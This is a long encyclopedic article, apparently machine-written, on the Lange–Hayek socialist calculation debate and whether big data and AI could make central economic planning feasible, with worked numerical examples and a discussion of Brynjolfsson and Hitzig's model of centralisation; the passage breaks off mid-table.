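# Artificial intelligence and central planning: the Lange–Hayek debate revisited

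## The exchange between Lange and Hayek

The socialist calculation debate is a dispute among economists over whether an economy without private ownership of capital can allocate its resources rationally. It began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Its best-known exchange, in the 1930s and 1940s, was between Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, and Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian who sided with Mises. They argued over central planning, in which one authority allocates an economy's resources by setting either quantities or prices. Lange held that a planning board could allocate resources at least as well as markets do, and Hayek disagreed. In an essay published in 1967, Lange declared that the computer had settled the matter. The debate revived after Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in 2016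 that big data would make a planned economy possible, and it now largely concerns AI.

### Mises's challenge

Mises was writing against Otto Neurath, a fellow Viennese. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Neurath thought the First World War had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money would become unnecessary.

Mises grants that planners can find out what consumers want. In the socialist state he imagines, people receive coupons for consumer goods and may swap what they get. Beer drinkers trade away their soft drinks, exchange ratios emerge (one cigar for five cigarettes, say), and people can use money in these trades. But the planners cannot find out the worth of things that nobody consumes, such as coal, steel and machine tools. The community owns all of these and nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices.

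Mises's example is a railway. A new line would make some freight cheaper to move, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machinery. A private company converts all of this into money and checks whether the savings exceed the cost. The socialist administration has only a list of hours and tonnes, so it cannot subtract the inputs from the savings and has to rely on what Mises calls "vague estimates".

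Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises answered with an example of two goods, P and Q, that each take ten hours in total. P requires eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. Q requires nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. Their labour values are equal, but P uses twice as much of the material, and the valuation should reflect that if the material is scarce.

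Mises allowed one exception, an economy in which nothing ever changed. It could keep copying the allocation the market had left behind, but he thought no such economy could exist. He also considered letting state enterprises charge one another, with a coal syndicate selling to an iron syndicate, for example. He rejected this because he thought prices could form only if each syndicate owned its means of production, and the system would then no longer be socialist. Mises asserts this more than he argues for it, which makes it the weakest step in the essay, and Lange went on to attack it.

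### The Lange–Lerner model

The Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already written the conditions of equilibrium in a socialist economy as a system of simultaneous equations whose solution is a set of prices. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, proposed a way to reach those prices without solving the equations. Abba Lerner, of the London School of Economics, corrected the scheme in the same issue of the journal. Economists call the result the Lange–Lerner model, a form of market socialism in which a board sets the prices of capital goods and publicly owned firms respond to them.

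Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, describes households in Lange's system as spending their income and choosing their jobs just as they would in a free market. Besides wages, they receive a social dividend, a share of what the publicly owned capital earns. Lange wanted to pay it as a percentage of the wage. Lerner, in *A Note on Socialist Economics* (1936), showed that this would draw too many people into the better-paid trades. Suppose job A pays £2 a week and job B, which is more unpleasant, pays £3. A dividend of 100 per cent raises these to £4 and £6, so workers move into B until the extra £2 only just makes up for its unpleasantness. But moving one of these workers from B to A would reduce output by only £1. If he were paid £5 in A, he would be £1 better off and nobody else would be worse off. The remedy is a dividend that does not depend on the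 wage.

Managers take prices as given. Lange told them to produce at the lowest average cost, and wanted each industry's output set where price equals that average. Lerner replaced this with the rule that became standard, under which managers produce at the least total cost and expand output as long as the price covers marginal cost, the cost of the next unit. The two rules give different results when a plant is running well below capacity. Suppose the next unit costs 4 to make, the average cost is 9, and buyers will pay 6. Under the average-cost rule, the plant cuts output until the price rises to 9, so people who would pay 6 for something that costs 4 go without. Under Lerner's rule, the plant keeps supplying them, even if it runs at a loss.

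That leaves the board to find the prices of capital goods by trial and error. It posts a price, then raises it if there is a shortage or lowers it if there is a surplus. In a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, the Warsaw economist Jacek Kochanowicz writes that Lange's board also decides the overall rate of investment. Lange counted this as an advantage because long-term projects would no longer depend on passing market sentiment.

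Suppose firms demand 100 − 2p units of a single capital good at price p, and suppliers offer 3p units. The board starts with a price of 15 and raises it by 0.1 for each unit of shortage.

| Round | Price | Demand | Supply | Shortage | Next change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 70 | 45 | 25 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 | +0.625 |
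| 4 | 19.375 | 61.25 | 58.125 | 3.125 | +0.3125 |

The price approaches 20, where demand and supply both equal 60. The scheme is clever mainly because the board can find this price by watching only the shortage, without knowing the two formulas.

The planning board does need luck or judgement to choose how far to move the price each round. The shortage at price p is 5 × (20 − p), so changing the price by 0.1 times the shortage halves its distance from 20 each round. At 0.4 times the shortage, the price would jump back and forth between 15 and 25 forever, and with any larger multiple it would swing further from 20 each round. Lange later admitted that he had assumed "without question" that the process converges. The problem is even harder in a whole economy, because a change in the price of steel also shifts demand for coal and lorries.

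For decades most economists thought Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes at length from a 1990 article by Robert Heilbroner, an American economist who was a student in the 1930s. Heilbroner recalled the appeal of Lange's idea that a board could simply watch the inventories in its warehouses instead of gathering all the information Mises had in mind, but by 1990 he thought Mises had been right.

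### Three different objections

Critics of Lange made at least three distinct objections, and a reply to one need not touch the others.

Lionel Robbins, a British economist, and Hayek both raised the computing objection in the 1930s. As Lange retold it, they accepted that the Pareto–Barone equations described an equilibrium but said that nobody could in practice solve thousands of them at once. Trial and error largely answers this, because the board in the example doesn't solve any equations. Hayek soon stopped pressing the point, and in *Socialist Calculation* (1940) he counted the proposal to compute values centrally among the closed chapters of the discussion.

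Hayek's best-known objection concerns knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he concedes that if someone had a complete list of preferences, resources and techniques, finding the best allocation would be pure logic, but he argues that no one has or could ever have that list. Much of it consists of facts about a particular time and place, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a half-filled steamer that a shipper could load. Only people close by know these facts, which soon change. A statistical office cannot collect them either, because statisticians have to group items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

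Prices are Hayek's solution to this difficulty. When a source of tin fails or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and users everywhere economise, most of them without knowing which of the two happened. The Austrian school economist Don Lavoie later named the difficulty the knowledge problem.

The tin example fits Lange's model fairly well, though. Lange's board would also raise the price of tin, and his managers would respond without knowing the cause. Hayek's argument is strongest against a board that sets output targets. Against a board that only sets prices, the argument depends on practical details. The board needs a list of goods to price, and a list short enough to administer will have one entry for lathes where buyers and sellers would distinguish hundreds by age, condition and place. The board also needs time to find the right prices. If demand in the numerical example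 rises to 120 − 2p while the board is still on its third round, the market-clearing price moves from 20 to 24 and the board has to start adjusting again. Real markets lag too, so the question is how fast each adjusts, and neither Lange nor Hayek had measurements of this.

A deeper difficulty is that the supply formula, 3p, treats the cost of production as a fact that managers already have. Hayek thought managers discover it under pressure from rivals who may find a cheaper way to produce. Discussing state monopolies told to charge a competitive price, he wrote in his chapter of *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935) that the necessary cost "cannot be known unless there is competition".

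The incentive objection concerns what managers do with the knowledge they have. Mises had argued that a manager without property can gain from success but bears only moral responsibility for a loss. He anticipated the reply that directors of large companies also manage other people's capital, and answered that those directors own shares or hope to. The difference between them and managers without property is therefore one of degree, and it is smaller where company directors hold few shares.

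Hayek's version goes deeper because it does not assume that managers are lazy or dishonest. All investment depends on forecasts, and capable people's forecasts differ, so the authority has to allocate capital on the basis of promises. When a venture fails, the authority has no objective test to tell a foolish risk from a sensible one that turned out badly, while a manager who never takes risks never has a loss to explain. Hayek therefore expected such a system to drift towards safe projects. He also asked whether the authority would take a machine from its present user because a second manager promised a higher return from it. Under capitalism, people who guess wrong lose their own capital and with it the means to keep investing, whereas under socialism an official would have to approve each move and nobody could say afterwards whose mistake it had been.

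Dishonesty makes things worse. In the price example, suppose the board has reached the right price of 20, but firms that can use 60 units order 85 so they can hoard some. The board sees a shortage of 25, just as it did at the start, and raises the price to 22.5. According to Kochanowicz, Hayek's 1940 article warned that checking on managers would take an army of controllers.

Hayek made a weaker claim than Mises had. In 1935 he wrote that it would be "illegitimate" to call the competitive schemes impossible in any absolute sense, but he thought the obstacles were serious and saw no way past them.

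### "The Computer and the Market"

Lange read Hayek's 1940 article that summer and promised an answer by the autumn. He did not write one then, according to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987). Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange's own views were moving towards a mixed economy with a full market mechanism. Lange then served communist Poland as ambassador to the United States and, from 1955, as chairman of its State Economic Council, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. He finally answered Hayek in a short essay called *The Computer and the Market*, a quarter of a century after Hayek's article.

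Lange opens by saying that if he were rewriting his 1936 article, he would ask Hayek and Robbins "so what's the trouble?", put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. The market, with its slow groping towards equilibrium, may be considered "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He means this fairly literally. He sees the market as a feedback mechanism that corrects its own errors, like a thermostat, but runs on people instead of circuits.

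In this comparison, the computer has several advantages over the market. It is faster, and it makes its trial runs inside the machine, whereas a market makes them on the real economy, which goes through gluts, shortages and business cycles and may never settle. Every price change in a market also makes some people richer and others poorer, and those who lose may resist the adjustment.

Lange limited the claim, though people who quote the line about the pre-electronic age often leave the limits out. He thought the market had to stay for economic processes that involve so many goods, or such awkward equations, that no computer could handle them or the machine would cost too much. Consumer goods already reached people through markets in socialist countries, and he saw no use in replacing those markets. Planners could forecast with a computer, but the forecasts would "have later to be confirmed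 by the actual working of the market".

Lange's boldest claim for the computer concerns long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but investment changes those conditions. For example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. Lange would have planners choose an objective, such as the fastest growth of national income, list the constraints, and use a computer to calculate shadow prices, the values that scarce resources would have under the best plan. He believed markets could never do this. Hayek would have answered that the constraints twenty years out are guesses, that people guess differently, and that someone has to bear the losses from wrong guesses.

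Lange's essay is a strong reply to the computing objection, and faster machines have made it stronger. But Hayek had moved on from that objection by 1940, and Lange does not mention the 1945 article. In one respect, Lange's position had become more vulnerable. The board of 1936 could find the price of 20 by watching a shortage. A computer can find it immediately from 100 − 2p = 3p, but only after somebody has entered the 100, the 2 and the 3. To do this for every capital good in every location, the planners would need exactly the list that Hayek said nobody has. *Socialismo calculo economico y funcion empresarial* (2024) quotes a passage that describes the issue as "whether the relevant data could become available to the central planning agency".

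Lange also doesn't discuss incentives. The numbers have to come from managers, who may gain by misreporting them, and a computer will solve the equations just as quickly if the numbers are false. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, two later advocates of planning by computer, acknowledge this problem in a 1993 passage that Boettke and Candela quote in *Problem with Technosocialism*. They write that planners need incentives as well as hardware and software, so that people will find it in their interest "to supply accurate information".

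## The case for planning with big data and AI, and the objections

Lange's computer could find the right price for a capital good only after somebody had entered the figures for demand and supply. The people who have reopened the debate since 2016 mostly start from this limitation. They argue that phones, payment services and online shops now record many of these figures automatically, and that AI can predict the rest.

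### What Jack Ma meant

Ma predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades because people now have so much data that "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". He also compared data to an X-ray machine for the world economy, in a passage quoted in English in Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* Some reports date the remark to 2017, but John Thornhill's Financial Times column *The Big Data revolution can revive the planned economy*, published in September 2017, says Ma made the argument "last year" at an economic conference.

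Ma, as Thornhill quotes him, says big data will "make the market smarter" and allow people to plan and predict market forces. He doesn't describe a board that sets prices or output targets, so what he calls a planned economy sounds more like a market with very good forecasts. Elcano Royal Institute's *100 years after the Russian Revolution* notes that he stops short of openly defending central planning.

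One objection, published in Mises Wire, is that records of past purchases cannot predict what people will want. As stated, this is wrong, because shops routinely forecast next week's milk sales from past sales. The objection is stronger for new products because, as Thornhill points out, consumers can hardly signal demand for something that doesn't exist yet. But entrepreneurs don't have that information either, and they often guess wrong. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, cite estimates that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and official figures showing that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. The comparison between markets and planning therefore depends on who gets to guess about new products and how quickly bad guesses are dropped.

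Ma's data also help mainly with the easier part of Mises's problem, finding out what consumers want, which Mises had already granted that planners could do. Mises Wire traces Ma's confidence to his shopping site, Taobao, and his payment service, Alipay, which both collect data on consumption. The difficulty Mises saw was with capital goods, and a record of who bought which shoes is only indirect evidence on whether to build a railway.

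Mises Wire also quotes the economist Joseph Salerno, who holds that without market prices even "literally all the knowledge in the world" would not let anyone allocate capital economically. Hayek conceded in 1945 that complete knowledge would make this possible. His position is more plausible, since anyone who had the supply and demand formulas could calculate the price without a market.

### State-owned platforms

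In *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (2017), Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li, two economists in Sichuan, offer a more detailed scheme. They argue that data are not enough. Unless institutions also change, they write, big data will differ only in amount from mid-twentieth-century computers, and planners will be unable to answer the old charge of "computer Utopia".

Wang and Li propose planning through online platforms, marketplaces that bring buyers and sellers together. Platforms tend towards monopoly because more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers. The operator already matches supply with demand and enforces the rules, much as a planner would. Wang and Li conclude that the state should own the monopolies, and suggest three companies, one each for data, e-commerce and financial services. Private investors could hold small stakes but would have no say in how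 the companies are run.

These companies would plan in two ways. For varied goods that sell in small numbers, sellers would post offers, customers would order in advance, and firms would make what they ordered. For standard goods, the platforms would pool records of browsing, purchases, travel, income and spending to forecast demand. They would then publish monthly, quarterly and annual catalogues to guide production, along with constantly updated indexes of supply and demand. State-owned and private firms would consult these and compete for customers.

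Wang and Li use a state-owned airport as their model. Air traffic control assigns take-off and landing times under a compulsory plan, and the airport company sets standards for everyone who trades there. Airlines choose their own routes and compete for passengers.

Take-off times at this airport are fully centrally planned, but most of the wider scheme is much looser, and nobody has to obey a catalogue. Economists call this indicative planning. Gmeiner and Harper quote a definition in which the state uses influence, subsidies and taxes "but does not compel". Wang and Li want firmer control in a few areas, such as energy prices and large infrastructure projects. Because the market would still operate nearly everywhere else, even if the scheme worked very well, it would not show that planners can do without a market. Wang and Li call the market economy by far the most innovative system so far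 and describe their own proposal as transitional.

Wang and Li's one direct challenge to Hayek is their claim that big data can find and use tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words or figures. The claim is reasonable for their examples, local customs and shopping habits. A customer may be unable to explain why she buys what she buys, yet a computer may detect a pattern in her purchases. A mechanic's feel for an old machine is harder to capture because it leaves few records. Wang and Li also concede that people create new tacit knowledge as they interact online.

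Another Chinese economist, He Da'an, is more cautious about the timing. In *市场型计划经济* ("Market-Type Planned Economy", 2023), he makes complete information for firms a basic condition of such a system and expects it to have no practical significance for a long time.

### Predicting wants and costs without prices

Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, went further in August 2026. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints an extract in which he writes that if AI fulfils even part of its promise, it could serve a socialist planned economy that "was never remotely realistic — until now". Sandbu thinks AI might do without prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost", and that its predictions could be better than any summary that prices give. The finance professor Craig Pirrong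 quotes this central step of the argument in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*.

This argument has some merit. Hayek admired the price system because it lets people act on very little information, but the information that prices leave out can matter. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer learns that tin is scarcer, but not why or for how long. A system with data showing that a mine had flooded and would reopen in six weeks could advise the manufacturer to run down its stocks instead of redesigning its product.

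Pirrong replies that Sandbu's AI would destroy its own source of data. It is supposed to learn about wants and costs from many market transactions, but if AI allocates the goods, "those transactions will never occur". This is a problem of preference revelation, which means learning what people want, and what they would give up for it, from their choices or reports. If an AI delivers a car to every household it expects to want one, it can observe who drives the car but not who would have given up a holiday to get it. Old sales records would help for a while but become less useful as products and tastes changed.

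The objection is much weaker against the Lange–Lerner model, which abolishes only the markets for capital goods. Households still spend their incomes as they please, so their shopping still generates records. Pirrong's example of a preference that AI could not predict is how much leisure a person would trade for goods, but in Lange's system people reveal at least some of this when they choose between jobs at different wages.

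Planners would still have some data even on capital goods, because firms that no longer bargain over the price of a machine still decide how many to order at the price the board has posted. In the first two rounds of the earlier example, firms ordered 70 units at a price of 15 and 65 units at 17.5, while suppliers offered 45 and then 52.5. Straight lines through these points give demand of 100 − 2p and supply of 3p, which are equal at a price of 20. A computer could therefore post the correct price in the third round, when Lange's board had only reached 18.75. Real demand curves bend and shift, so the computer would need more rounds, but AI could still plausibly speed up trial-and-error pricing a good deal. However, it would do so by using prices, which is nearly the opposite of what Sandbu has in mind.

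Financial markets are a harder case for Lange because his model has no obvious substitute for them. Pirrong argues that trading in these markets draws out scattered and often tacit information about where capital should go. A trader who thinks the market has undervalued a company can buy its shares and profit if she is right. Publicly owned firms have no shares to trade, and orders for lathes at a posted price don't reveal which of two untested projects should get the capital.

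Pirrong also argues that AI is limited by the historical data it was trained on, so it cannot adapt when a machine breaks or somebody finds a better way to use it. This is less convincing, since a trained system can read live reports from a factory. His argument about private information is stronger, because live reports are of little use if the people who write them gain by misreporting. Employees know many things that their employers don't, and companies already put great effort into designing accounts and pay schemes to draw this information out.

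### A factory that reports 80

Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year. The manager earns a bonus for meeting the target, which the planners base on the manager's own report of its capacity and raise whenever output exceeds it. Reporting 100 would leave no slack for a breakdown, so the manager reports 80. Making 100 would expose the false report, so the factory makes 80 too. When the planners use AI to compare reports with output, the two match every year. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the manager controls both numbers.

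Gmeiner and Harper expect this sort of behaviour throughout an AI-planned economy. Managers might want easier targets or more resources, or keep on too many workers to win favour locally. Gmeiner and Harper compare such managers to motorists who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use the car-pool lane. They think such abuses would be hard to detect because a planning system has to take the information it receives as given.

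That seems too pessimistic, because planners can check one source against another. If the machines stand idle for a fifth of the week, or a similar factory makes 100 units with the same equipment, the report of 80 looks suspicious. But the manager can respond by running the machines slowly or scheduling long repairs, and the managers of similar factories may hold back together. Better monitoring therefore makes cheating harder but does not end it. It works best for things a sensor can count, and worst when a worker knows a faster way to set up a machine and keeps quiet about it.

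Alternatively, the planners could reward honest reporting. Suppose they replace the bonus with a payment to the manager of 2 for every unit in the report, plus 1 for every unit made beyond it, minus 3 for every unit of shortfall.

| Report | Output | Pay for the report | Adjustment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 80 | 100 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
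| 120 | 100 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

The manager now does best by reporting 100 and making 100, because a promised unit earns more than an unpromised one, and failing to make a promised unit costs more than promising it earned. Economists call a rule with this property incentive compatible, and planners don't need AI to use one.

Planners do need to keep their word. Suppose they treat 100 as the new normal after the first year and cut the pay for it to 140. Compared with a manager who goes on reporting and making 80 for 160 a year, the honest manager gains 40 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year, and is worse off overall by the fourth. Managers who expect this will go back to reporting 80. Better data could make the problem worse, because planners who see more clearly what a factory can produce will be more tempted to raise the target. The extra 40 in pay must also be enough to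 justify the effort of making 20 more units. Otherwise, 80 is still the manager's better choice.

Even a truthful report does not help if the planners reward the wrong thing. Thornhill retells a story from the Russian journalist Otto Latsis, who visited a Soviet maker of roof tiles. All of the company's investment was going into a separate plant that destroyed imperfect tiles to stop workers selling them on the black market. The planners had given this plant demanding targets for quantity, so it had reason to smash tiles that were nearly perfect, and it could have done so while reporting every figure accurately.

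Private companies have similar trouble with division heads who push for easy targets. But a company that makes 80 units when it could make 100 may lose customers to a rival, even if the rival has never seen its books. Publicly owned factories could compete in the same way if the planners let new ones open and failing ones close. The planners would then have to decide who gets the capital to open a factory, which was Hayek's question about investment.

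### Discovery

An honest manager can report only the methods that the factory already knows. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, two economists in the Austrian tradition, base the main academic argument against planning with AI on this limit. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), they ask whether AI could organise a society as its advocates promise, leaving aside whether the aims are good. They answer that better computation cannot replace discovery through market competition.

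Suppose, for instance, that the capital good from the earlier example could be made more cheaply by a method nobody has tried, and that suppliers using it would offer 8p units instead of 3p. The right price would then be 10 instead of 20, and firms would use 80 units instead of 60. Until somebody tries the method, the 8 won't be in any database, and even the fastest computer will still calculate a price of 20.

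Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) describes the Austrian view as holding that it is "literally impossible" for a planner to foresee everything a market would produce. That is surely right, but nobody in a market foresees it either. To prove that planning does worse, the Austrians need to show that a planned economy would find fewer new methods, or find them later.

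Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, dispute Boettke and Candela's conclusion that huge advances in computing make no difference. They argue that these advances have important implications for whether socialist planning is feasible. AI could affect discovery, for example by finding a cheaper production method. Gmeiner and Harper accept that AI can work out new combinations of inputs and identify possible profits. They call this product development and reserve the word "entrepreneurship" for something less programmed, but this distinction hardly affects the benefit of having a cheaper machine.

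The number of people who can act on an idea matters more. If an AI proposes ten new methods, somebody has to build ten test plants and shut down the ones that fail. In a market, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another, whereas an idea rejected by a single planning authority goes no further. A socialist economy could fund several rival development agencies, which would help, but it would also need a way to tell a bad agency from an unlucky one, which the case for better computation does not provide.

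Some people in China have suggested that finance is already halfway to planning because machines now make investment decisions. In *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons*, the economist Xu Chenggang (2018) replies that every technological revolution has come from markets and private entrepreneurs, and that planners can only follow. This is too sweeping, since the internet grew out of research that the American government funded. A simpler answer is that machines have made trading faster, but finance is still a market, because the trading programs belong to different owners, who bet against one another and lose money when they are wrong.

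### Gmeiner and Harper's conditions

In about 2020, Gmeiner and Harper adapted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. In their version, AI can plan an economy if the results are indistinguishable from those of an unplanned one. They think AI "seriously undermines" the calculation arguments of Mises and Hayek, but they expect AI to fail the test and conclude that socialism is still not viable.

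Several of Gmeiner and Harper's conditions concern information. The system would need reliable figures on what goes into every production process, because a mistake about one material spreads to all the products that use it. It would also have to predict what foreign economies will do, since it cannot control them. Because some predictions will be wrong, they recommend that the system make only small changes in each period. They saw little hope that the algorithms of the time could extract dependable signals from such noisy data. AI has improved enormously since then, so this is the most dated part of their case, although a better algorithm still has trouble detecting that a factory has understated its capacity if the factory limits its output to match.

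Another condition is room for entrepreneurs, which is inherently hard for a planner to provide. To enforce a plan, the AI has to detect departures from it, and an entrepreneur by definition does something nobody has done successfully before. Gmeiner and Harper consider a remedy from China, where the government let firms "grow out of the plan" by selling freely once they had met the state's goals. An AI planner could similarly leave small businesses alone, but Gmeiner and Harper expect it would take control of the successful ones as they grew.

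Finally, someone has to specify the system's goals in great detail. Gmeiner and Harper give the example of a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. The patient gets the drug if the goal is to preserve life, but the money goes to patients with a better outlook if the goal is to gain the most health from the resources available. A planner has to settle thousands of such cases in advance or let the algorithm settle them.

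They argue that a market avoids this because resources go to whoever values them most. But value here means willingness to pay, so a rich patient can outbid a poorer one who would benefit more. The objection also applies mainly to planners who decide directly who gets what. In the Lange–Lerner model, households' spending settles most questions about consumer goods, so the planners need explicit goals mainly for the social dividend and the rate of investment.

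## What formal models and simulations show

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) mathematically model part of the question that Gmeiner and Harper address in words when they set out their conditions for an AI planner. They model a company rather than a country, and ask who should have the authority to decide how to use an asset (the "decision rights"). They conclude that powerful AI shifts the best allocation of these rights from local managers towards headquarters.

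### A headquarters and two cafés

One illustration is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree on who will own the cafés, and then each invests effort. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters might build the chain's reputation. Contracts cannot specify these investments because nobody can foresee everything the contracts should cover. Finally, the cafés earn money and the three divide it. Each party supplies all of its own effort but keeps only part of what that effort earns, so everyone tends to invest too little. The best ownership arrangement is the one that most reduces this underinvestment.

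Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the money using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in a random order. They assume that the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and can only work alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. For an extra hour of effort, she receives half of what it would earn if she worked alone, a sixth of what it would earn if she worked only with headquarters, and a third of what it earns when all three work together. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison depends on the other two.

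Two numbers determine those parts. The first, λ, is the gain from coordinating assets, which multiplies the value of effort when both cafés are under joint direction. The second, α, is the share of the value without coordination that a manager can produce alone with her own café. Suppose α is 0.2 and an extra hour earns $12 when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of the $12 plus half of the $2.40 she could earn alone, for a total of $3.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but coordination makes her hour with headquarters worth λ × $12, and she gets a sixth of that.

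Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ is above 1.6, or in general above 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is always better above this threshold. Below the threshold, central ownership may still be better if the extra effort at headquarters is worth more than the effort the managers withhold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge by splitting each café into a building and the knowledge needed to run it. At first only the local manager can hold this knowledge, and the building is useless without it. Even if headquarters owns both buildings, when it works with one manager they can't use the other café, because neither of them knows how to run it. The manager's reward therefore no longer includes the coordination gain, and she gets $2 instead of $3.20. Headquarters now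 has the same incentive under both arrangements, so the managers should own the cafés, however large λ is.

AI reverses this result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that digitise old records, learn rules of thumb from transcripts of skilled workers, and find patterns that no person could list. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the building, λ matters again.

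| Who can hold the local knowledge | λ | Manager's reward if headquarters owns the cafés | Manager's reward if managers own them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager | any value | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| Anyone | 1.3 | $2.60 | $3.20 |
| Anyone | 2 | $4.00 | $3.20 |

### How many cafés headquarters can handle

Headquarters may have all the knowledge it needs and still be unable to use it, because people can think about only so much at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N assets, of which headquarters can process only K. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

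λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, this reduces to the earlier 1 + 3α. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.0 when headquarters can process 20 of them, so coordination would have to make a manager's effort six times as valuable. When headquarters can process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2, and a gain of a little over 20 per cent is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can take in hundreds of pages or more at once, look up facts in huge databases and answer faster than before.

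The steep fall depends heavily on one assumption. In the equations, a café that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when headquarters works with that café's manager. Such a café would more plausibly carry on much as before, without the benefits of coordination. If it kept its ordinary value, the threshold would be 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), which is much lower when K is small.

| Cafés headquarters can process | Threshold in the model | Threshold if neglected cafés keep their ordinary value |
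|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The direction of the result is the same in both versions. But central ownership might have been worthwhile in many companies long before AI, so the effect of AI might be smaller.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ, α or K for any real company. They also assume that λ is the same for every combination of assets, although coordinating two cafés on the same street is surely worth more than coordinating two in different countries. In their model, headquarters acquires complete and true knowledge, so there is no counterpart to the factory manager who reports 80.

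Extending the model from companies to whole economies is harder still. The model has no prices or rival chains, and managers cannot deal with one another, so even a café's owner has to go through headquarters to work with anybody else. It therefore leaves out Hayek's alternative to a planner, a market in which people trade directly. All three parties also end up working together under either arrangement, so ownership changes only how hard they try beforehand. The model can support a claim about how far AI will centralise a company that already has a headquarters, but it provides little evidence on whether a planning board could replace trade between companies.

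Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralization. AI may handle common situations well but rare ones badly, a distant controller may respond too slowly, and the law may require a human decision. They expect such cases to become less common as AI improves. This follows fairly naturally from their premise of an AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. But communication delays would remain, as would any laws people chose to keep.

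### Knowledge can also flow outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment, the Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb objects that the model puts tacit knowledge in the wrong place. In a franchise, much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could spread headquarters' expertise, so that a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

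In the model, Goldfarb's argument corresponds to a higher α, the share a manager can achieve alone. If headquarters can process all 100 cafés and AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 1.2 to about 1.8, so with a λ of 1.5, central ownership is no longer certain to be better. However, α cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot rise above about 2.0. If coordination more than doubles the value of effort, central ownership is better however capable the managers become. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge may also flow outwards, but reply that central ownership will still be better where assets depend heavily on one another.

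Goldfarb adds that coordination does not require common ownership. Online marketplaces give small sellers shared systems for payments and delivery, but the sellers still decide what to stock. He also expects AI to spread widely, citing a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. However, a few suppliers could still control the AI that millions of people use. Goldfarb partly accepts this, and thinks that both competition between models and rules allowing open models will affect whether AI decentralises anything.

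Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted a billion-dollar company with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. One person would make all the decisions inside the company, but an economy could contain thousands of such companies. A model of a single company cannot show how many there would be.

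### Calculating a plan

For a whole economy, economists can estimate the computing work directly. The usual starting point is an input–output matrix, a table of how much of each product it takes to make one unit of every other product. Suppose there are only two products, coal and steel. A unit of coal takes 0.2 units of coal and 0.4 of steel, and a unit of steel takes 0.3 of coal and 0.1 of steel. In the matrix, each column is the recipe for one product:

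A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]

The plan gives consumers 60 units of coal and 30 of steel. The mines and steelworks have to make more than this because they use some of both products themselves. The plan therefore has to satisfy x = Ax + d, where x is total output, Ax is what the mines and steelworks use, and d is what consumers receive.

A planner can solve this by repeated correction. Making the first 60 units of coal and 30 of steel uses up 21 units of coal and 27 of steel, so the planner raises the targets to 81 and 57. The extra output also requires inputs, so the planner corrects the targets again.

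| Round | Coal | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 |
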